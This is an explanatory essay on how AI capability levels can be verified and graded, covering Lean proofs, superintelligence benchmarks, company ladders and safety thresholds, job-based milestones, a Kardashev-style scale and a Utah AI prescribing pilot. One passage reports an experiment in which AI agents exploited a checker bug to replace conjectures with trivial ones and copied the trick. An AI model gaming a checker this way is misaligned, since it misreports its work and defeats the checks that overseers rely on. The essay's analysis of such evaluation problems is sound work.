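Mathematical proofs can have the same property. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. A version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, followed within a day, and OpenAI published both versions later that month.

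To check a proof in Lean, someone first writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's language. The proof must then derive the theorem from axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects any that breaks the rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone finds it easy to follow. A mathematician who could never have found the proof can therefore be sure that the theorem is true.

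People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automated checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. For a famous conjecture, this risk is manageable because the statement is usually much shorter than the proof and many specialists can compare it with the original.

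The local smoothing problem had been open for 35 years, so the proof is strong evidence of a result beyond what people had achieved. It is weaker evidence that people could not have achieved it, because human mathematicians had settled one of the two related conjectures, the Kakeya conjecture, in three dimensions just the year before and might have gone further.

Other fields have their own checks. Genewein and colleagues list AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices and discovered nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. An engineer can count the operations in an algorithm and show that a flaw can be exploited. Physical experiments may be reliable checks, but slow ones. An AI might propose a new drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to find out whether patients lived longer.

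In some fields, judging work is about as hard as producing it. Burnell and colleagues note that the quality of a creative work is highly subjective, especially when the work has entirely new features. Genewein and colleagues add that artists, audiences, critics and institutions all help determine the value of art, and that people may recognise it only later. If an AI wrote a novel, no procedure like Lean's could establish whether it was better than *Middlemarch*.

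Long-term policy has a different problem. One pension plan may really be better than another, but a government that adopts the first can't also observe the next fifty years under the second. To judge the plans in advance, officials would have to understand the economy roughly as well as the system that proposed them. If the system understood it far better than they did, they could miss some of its mistakes, and a persuasive bad plan might look just like an excellent one.

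### What narrow successes add up to

AlphaFold and Stockfish are superhuman, but each does only one thing, so their success is hardly any evidence about whether a system can be graded as generally superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude such systems from their definition of superintelligence. A single system that proved new theorems, found security flaws and designed better algorithms would be much stronger evidence.

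Even then, its successes wouldn't be a fair sample of human work. Tasks that software can check are also the easiest to train on, because developers can reward a model for every correct answer without paying a person to judge it. We should therefore expect AI to be strongest where its results are easiest to verify. This fits METR's finding that systems do much worse when people judge their work as a whole.

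Random sampling, which works well for AGI, only partly solves the problem. Suppose that testers draw 1,000 tasks from an agreed list and can reliably compare the system with the best humans on 400 of them. The system wins 390 and loses 10. It is superhuman at between 39 and 99 per cent of the sample, depending on how well it did the 600 tasks that nobody could judge. A larger sample wouldn't narrow that range much, because the uncertainty comes from the difficulty of judging the tasks.

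For now, it is easier to show that a system isn't superintelligent than to show that it is. The definitions require superhuman performance on virtually all tasks, so the testers can't award the grade. But they could have refused it if the system had lost 200 of the 400 comparisons, because it could then be superhuman at no more than 80 per cent of the sample, however it did on the rest.

Genewein and colleagues consider how to design a finite, practical benchmark for general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem. The options they list include contests between AI systems and tests in which one AI sets problems for another. These wouldn't require human opponents, and they could rank systems far above human level, as tournaments already do for chess programs. But like chess ratings, the results would only show how a system compares with the others in the pool.

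Graders could also miss a superintelligence because of the tasks they choose. Genewein and colleagues doubt that people would recognise one if they gave it only mundane work. A system that could transform chemistry might score the same as a competent office assistant on a test of drafting routine emails.

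## Can each level have its own target instead of a shared end?

Each level of a ladder can have its own target, and several AI ladders work this way. A low level might require a system to hold a conversation, and a high one to run a research project. The ladder's designers then don't have to describe a final product or find one scale that covers both abilities. But they must justify the order of the levels, because a system that can run a research project may not be able to hold a conversation. This problem doesn't arise on an open-topped scale such as METR's time horizon, where a system that reaches 40 hours has already passed 20.

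It therefore helps to ask, for each of these ladders, whether anyone can test its levels now, whether a system that passes one level must also pass those below it, and what a pass shows about general ability.

### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a ladder of five levels. Bloomberg reproduced the document, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels' definitions. Quartz and NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving* add some details.

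| Level | Name | OpenAI's wording | Details from press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | |
| 2 | Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Acts for a user for several days |
| 4 | Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Comes up with new innovations |
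| 5 | Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | |

These descriptions are too short to serve as tests. A program that checks the weather every hour for a week takes actions for several days, but it is almost certainly not what OpenAI meant by an agent. Level 4 could be easy or hard to reach, since a search engine can aid in invention without inventing anything. Level 5 is also unclear because "organisation" covers both a village bakery and Toyota. Fortune (2024) warned that the tiers might make OpenAI's progress towards AGI look more systematic and metrics-based than it was.

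Critics also objected that the five stages are distinct applications rather than levels. A taxi firm can operate without inventors or anyone with a doctorate, so an AI could do the firm's work at Level 5 without reaching Level 4 or perhaps even Level 2. Conversely, AlphaFold has helped scientists make discoveries but can't hold a conversation.

In the 1940s, the sociologist Louis Guttman worked out how to check whether a set of yes-or-no tests forms a ladder. On a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who passes a harder test also passes all the easier ones. Five tests allow 32 combinations of passes and failures, but only six fit a ladder: no passes, the first test only, the first two, and so on up to all five. Someone could write a test for each of OpenAI's five stages, try them on many systems and count the results that don't fit. If there were hardly any, the stages would work as a ladder in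 practice, even though their definitions don't guarantee the order.

The order has some merit as a forecast. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, agents became common products in 2025, and AI proved famous conjectures in 2026. But a given system needn't acquire abilities in the order companies developed them.

According to Quartz, OpenAI's executives placed the company at Level 1 in July 2024, and a spokesperson said it was close to Level 2. That September, chief executive Sam Altman said the o1 model had reached Level 2. Two years later, executives described the company's position in terms of AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that OpenAI executives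 put the company 80 per cent of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026.

These statements are hard to reconcile unless the executives had different definitions in mind. The five stages alone also can't justify the 80 per cent figure. A system at Level 4 has passed four of the five levels, but nobody knows whether the last step is a fifth of the work or most of it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, by late November, Altman and Brockman wanted AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each step up. Such an agreement would need steps that a rival company or a government could check, and the five stages would be of little use for that.

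### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI companies already set more specific thresholds in their safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities the companies look for and the precautions they will take. The companies revise these frameworks regularly, and the examples below come from 2025 versions.

| Framework | Threshold | Evidence that a model has passed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Novices with the model do much better at relevant tasks than novices with only the tools of 2021 |
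| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI, at comparable cost | The model matches the results of such teams without human help |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The model can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | AI advances as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024 |

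OpenAI's threshold specifies a harm, while the other two concern the automation of AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can manage.

Testers could check OpenAI's threshold with a controlled trial, using a harmless microbe in place of a dangerous one. Suppose 20 of 50 novices complete the laboratory work with the model, and 8 of 50 complete it without. The difference is 24 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 17 points. The model almost certainly helps, but the true benefit could be anywhere from 7 to 41 points. OpenAI would still have to decide how large a benefit is "meaningful", and whether success with the harmless microbe shows that novices could make a weapon.

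Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to confirm because it covers any such team. Testers could show that a model falls short by finding one team whose work it can't do, but success with three teams wouldn't prove that it can replace a fourth.

Anthropic's threshold is the most precise of the three. It refers to effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of growth in a single year would be roughly 1,200-fold (35 × 35).

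A precise threshold doesn't help much if the measurement is imprecise. Lifland and colleagues report METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR may measure progress differently from Anthropic, but if the two measures are roughly equivalent, the best estimate is right at the threshold and the true figure could easily be on either side.

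Passing one of these thresholds doesn't always mean passing a lower one. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the level below dramatic acceleration was reached when a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A lab that doubled its pace with excellent AI assistants, but still needed junior researchers for a few tasks the assistants couldn't do, would have passed the upper threshold but not the lower one.

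OpenAI's own figures show how this might happen. In mid-August 2026, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). But people still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the median researcher using coding agents used more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Researchers can use agents this heavily even if the agents couldn't do the job alone.

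Safety thresholds are useful even though they show little about general ability. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen requires precautions even if it is bad at unrelated tasks. The thresholds also partly answer Gebru and Torres's objection that nobody can properly test a system with no defined use, because testers can find out whether a model helps with one particular harm without anticipating everything people might do with it.

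### Levels that name a job

A job is a more familiar target than a list of abilities because employers already judge whether people can do it. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) defined a "superhuman coder" as an AI that can do the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. It defined a "superhuman AI researcher" in the same way, using the best human researcher as the standard.

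The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast, has since based its definitions on a company's choices. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI for coding that the leading AI company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI.

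This milestone is a lower bar than it may appear, because a company that reaches it may still find its human researchers useful. The milestone compares AI alone with people alone, but in practice a company can have both. An AI might outperform the best human team and still do better with a few people to choose its projects.

Giving the same project to an AI-only team and a human-only team would test the milestone, but the result could be misleading. The project might happen to favour one side, and the people might be out of practice at working without AI. OpenAI reported that humans frequently intervened and controlled priorities, which suggests that its agents hadn't reached this level by September 2026, but its reports don't directly compare AI-only and human-only teams.

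People can forecast a milestone like this without saying what AI will ultimately become, since the milestone itself serves as the end point. On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their methods gave somewhat different dates:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and learning from experiments, gave July or September 2027.
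- Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research and development AI has automated gave late 2027.
- Extending AI researchers' own reports of how much faster they work with AI gave mid-2028.
- The group's main model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate for November, gave a median of February 2027.

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters rely heavily on METR's estimate, which is very uncertain. They were also surprised by how much AI was apparently speeding up progress by November. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that much speed-up a chance of less than 4 per cent, and they couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why the model was wrong. Defining the milestone clearly lets people check the forecast but doesn't make it more likely to be right.

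Connecting a job to an existing measurement is also difficult. The group originally forecast the Automated Coder from METR's time horizons, but acknowledged in August that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to the job, or whether any finite one does. It now prefers to measure "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and to project the growth of that factor minus one. If engineers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI and the excess of 0.5 doubled every six months, they would work twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year, and five times as fast after eighteen months. Somebody still has to decide how much uplift would make the human engineers dispensable.

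Whether a Superhuman AI Researcher must also be an Automated Coder depends on how strictly one reads the definitions. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion, proposes that each milestone refers to the weakest skill that would hold up the work. Amdahl's Law, a rule from computing, describes how much a process speeds up when only part of it becomes faster. If coding takes half of a research project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. On this reading, the AI researcher has to be good at every part of the job, including coding, so the higher milestone implies the lower one.

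Judging an AI by which team a company would choose is a looser standard. A company might prefer an AI team with brilliant ideas and mediocre coding to a human team that was good at both. The AI would then count as a Superhuman AI Researcher but perhaps not as an Automated Coder. The group could rule this out by requiring the AI to pass the coding test first.

Both milestones concern only AI research. An AI that could do all of it would need to write, program, plan and reason, but it might never have had to comfort a patient or cross-examine a witness. Forecasters care about the milestone partly because they expect such a system to speed up the development of AI that can do these other things. That prediction is about later systems and doesn't measure how general this one is.

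### Numerical gates from 0 to 5

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to define levels of AI with numbers instead of short descriptions. The scale is named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked imaginary civilisations by how much energy they could use. Its levels run from AAI-0, a program that follows a fixed script, through AAI-4, "Full AGI", to AAI-5, superintelligence. Most of the requirements for moving up a level are minimum scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for ten abilities, one of which (control of a robot's body) is optional.

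The table compares the gates for AAI-2, "Self-Improving AI", and AAI-4. It also includes an imaginary agent whose scores Chojecki made up to illustrate AAI-2.

| Ability | Needed for AAI-2 | Imaginary agent | Needed for AAI-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Generality | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Use of tools | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
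| Self-revision | Above 0 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Coordination | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of its stated probabilities | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Work done per dollar | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

To reach AAI-2, a system must also improve itself for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. It must keep at least 80 per cent of its original performance for a week, without human repairs, while testers change the websites and software it uses. The imaginary agent improves for nine days and keeps 86 per cent of its performance, so it passes.

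AAI-4 requires the system to match human professionals in every family of tasks and to keep improving across domains at or above a minimum rate. The system must also find and install a new kind of tool by itself, and the improvement it gains must disappear when testers remove the tool. This last check is useful because it shows whether the tool caused the improvement.

Chojecki calls the thresholds "defaults" and doesn't derive them from experiments or from any particular use. The paper doesn't explain why the planning threshold for AAI-2 should be 0.50 rather than 0.45. It gives no value for the minimum rate of improvement, only a symbol and a requirement that testers publish the value in advance.

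The scores depend on further choices. Chojecki gives the example of an agent that builds itself a better search index:

1. Its score on a retrieval test rises from 0.78 to 0.84.
2. An unmodified copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so the agent's change accounts for a gain of only 0.04.
3. The agent did 90 per cent of the work of the revision itself, so it gets credit for 0.036.
4. Testers divide this by a target gain. If the target is 0.10, the result is 0.36.

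AAI-3, the level between these two, requires a self-revision score of at least 0.40. If this were the agent's only revision and no further adjustment applied, the agent would fail. With a target of 0.08 instead of 0.10, the same revision would score 0.45 and the agent would pass.

Some of the numbers also conflict. Chojecki suggests an extra gate that requires at least 85 per cent of the items a system retrieves to be correct and no more than 5 per cent to be wrong. Since every item is one or the other, the second condition already requires at least 95 per cent to be correct, which makes the first redundant. The formula for the overall index gives zero to any system that scores zero on one of the abilities it counts, but an imaginary agent in the paper scores zero for self-revision and has an index of 0.40. Testers would probably have noticed these problems if they had tried the scale on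 real systems, but the paper is theoretical and leaves the actual tasks to future work.

The lower levels also don't build on each other. AAI-0 and AAI-1 require a self-revision score of exactly zero, while AAI-2 requires more than zero, so a system that reaches AAI-2 no longer meets the definition of AAI-1. If a developer stops an AAI-4 system from modifying itself for safety, the system's grade drops to AAI-1 even though it can still do the same work.

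The gate for superintelligence has a different problem, which is that a system can pass with a small advantage if the test has enough tasks. In each family of tasks, the system must beat teams of human experts by a set number of standard errors, such as two, and the standard error shrinks as testers add tasks. Suppose the system is better by 0.01 on average, and the difference varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.02, so the system leads by only half a standard error and fails. With 1,600 tasks, the standard error is 0.005, and the same advantage passes. Passing therefore shows that the advantage is real but doesn't show that it is large. The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence at least requires a large advantage, though its size is hard to measure.

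Chojecki also proves that, under certain assumptions, a system at AAI-3 will become superintelligent in finite time. One assumption is that any ability below the required level keeps rising by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources. For example, a planning score of 0.7 that rises by at least 0.01 per unit will reach 0.9 within 20 units. The conclusion follows easily, but anyone who doubts that such systems would keep improving will reject the assumption.

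*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), published less than three weeks after the first paper, requires a system to reach a threshold in every family of tasks. The system's score in each family is its worst result on any of the approved tests. If the thresholds never fall from one level to the next, passing one level implies passing all those below. This fixes the problem with the order, but the thresholds are now symbols without numbers. AAI-2 now means a broadly capable assistant with a short memory, and sustained self-improvement first appears in the description of AAI-4.

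Chojecki's ladder would reveal more about general ability than the other AI ladders in this section, because it tests many abilities and penalises gaps. Before anyone could use it, someone would have to choose the tasks, measure how well human experts do them and justify the thresholds.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

Ladders with separate targets are easiest to use when there is a real job with clear limits. On 5 October 2026 a pilot began in Utah that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne medication to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. Human oversight loosens in stages:

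| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| From there to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

Utah has specified the task and the conditions under which the AI can do it, which is most of a mission specification. Anyone with the records can see which stage the pilot has reached. The stages are also cumulative, because the AI can't treat its 501st patient until it has treated the first 500.

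But an AI could reach these patient numbers while prescribing badly, so the stages also need a limit on errors to serve as tests. If doctors found no serious error among the first 100 patients, the rule of three would put the serious error rate below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. After 500 patients without one, the bound would be 0.6 per cent. That rate might be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for a drug that can cause birth defects, as some acne pills can. The short list of treatments therefore matters at least as much as the number of patients.

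The last stage also makes errors harder to notice. Suppose one prescription in 200 is unsuitable and a doctor checks 20 a week. The doctor would see an unsuitable one only about one week in ten. These checks may be enough to catch a sudden collapse in quality, but a small decline could continue for months.

The AI can move up this ladder without becoming more capable. The same software could treat the first patient and the thousandth, and only the evidence about it would change. The pilot resembles the upper technology readiness levels, where a grade applies to a technology in a particular use. If Nolla Health wanted its AI to prescribe for eczema, the evidence from acne patients would have limited relevance, and it would make sense to return to full approval by a doctor.

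Utah already allows another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. That AI covers far more drugs than Nolla's, but it renews prescriptions that a doctor has already decided on, whereas Nolla's AI has to make the first decision. Neither job includes the other, so permitting one is no reason to permit the other. If the state approved fifty such pilots, it would know of fifty things that AI can safely do in medicine. To estimate what share of a doctor's work AI could do, it would still need a list of that work and a fair sample from it.
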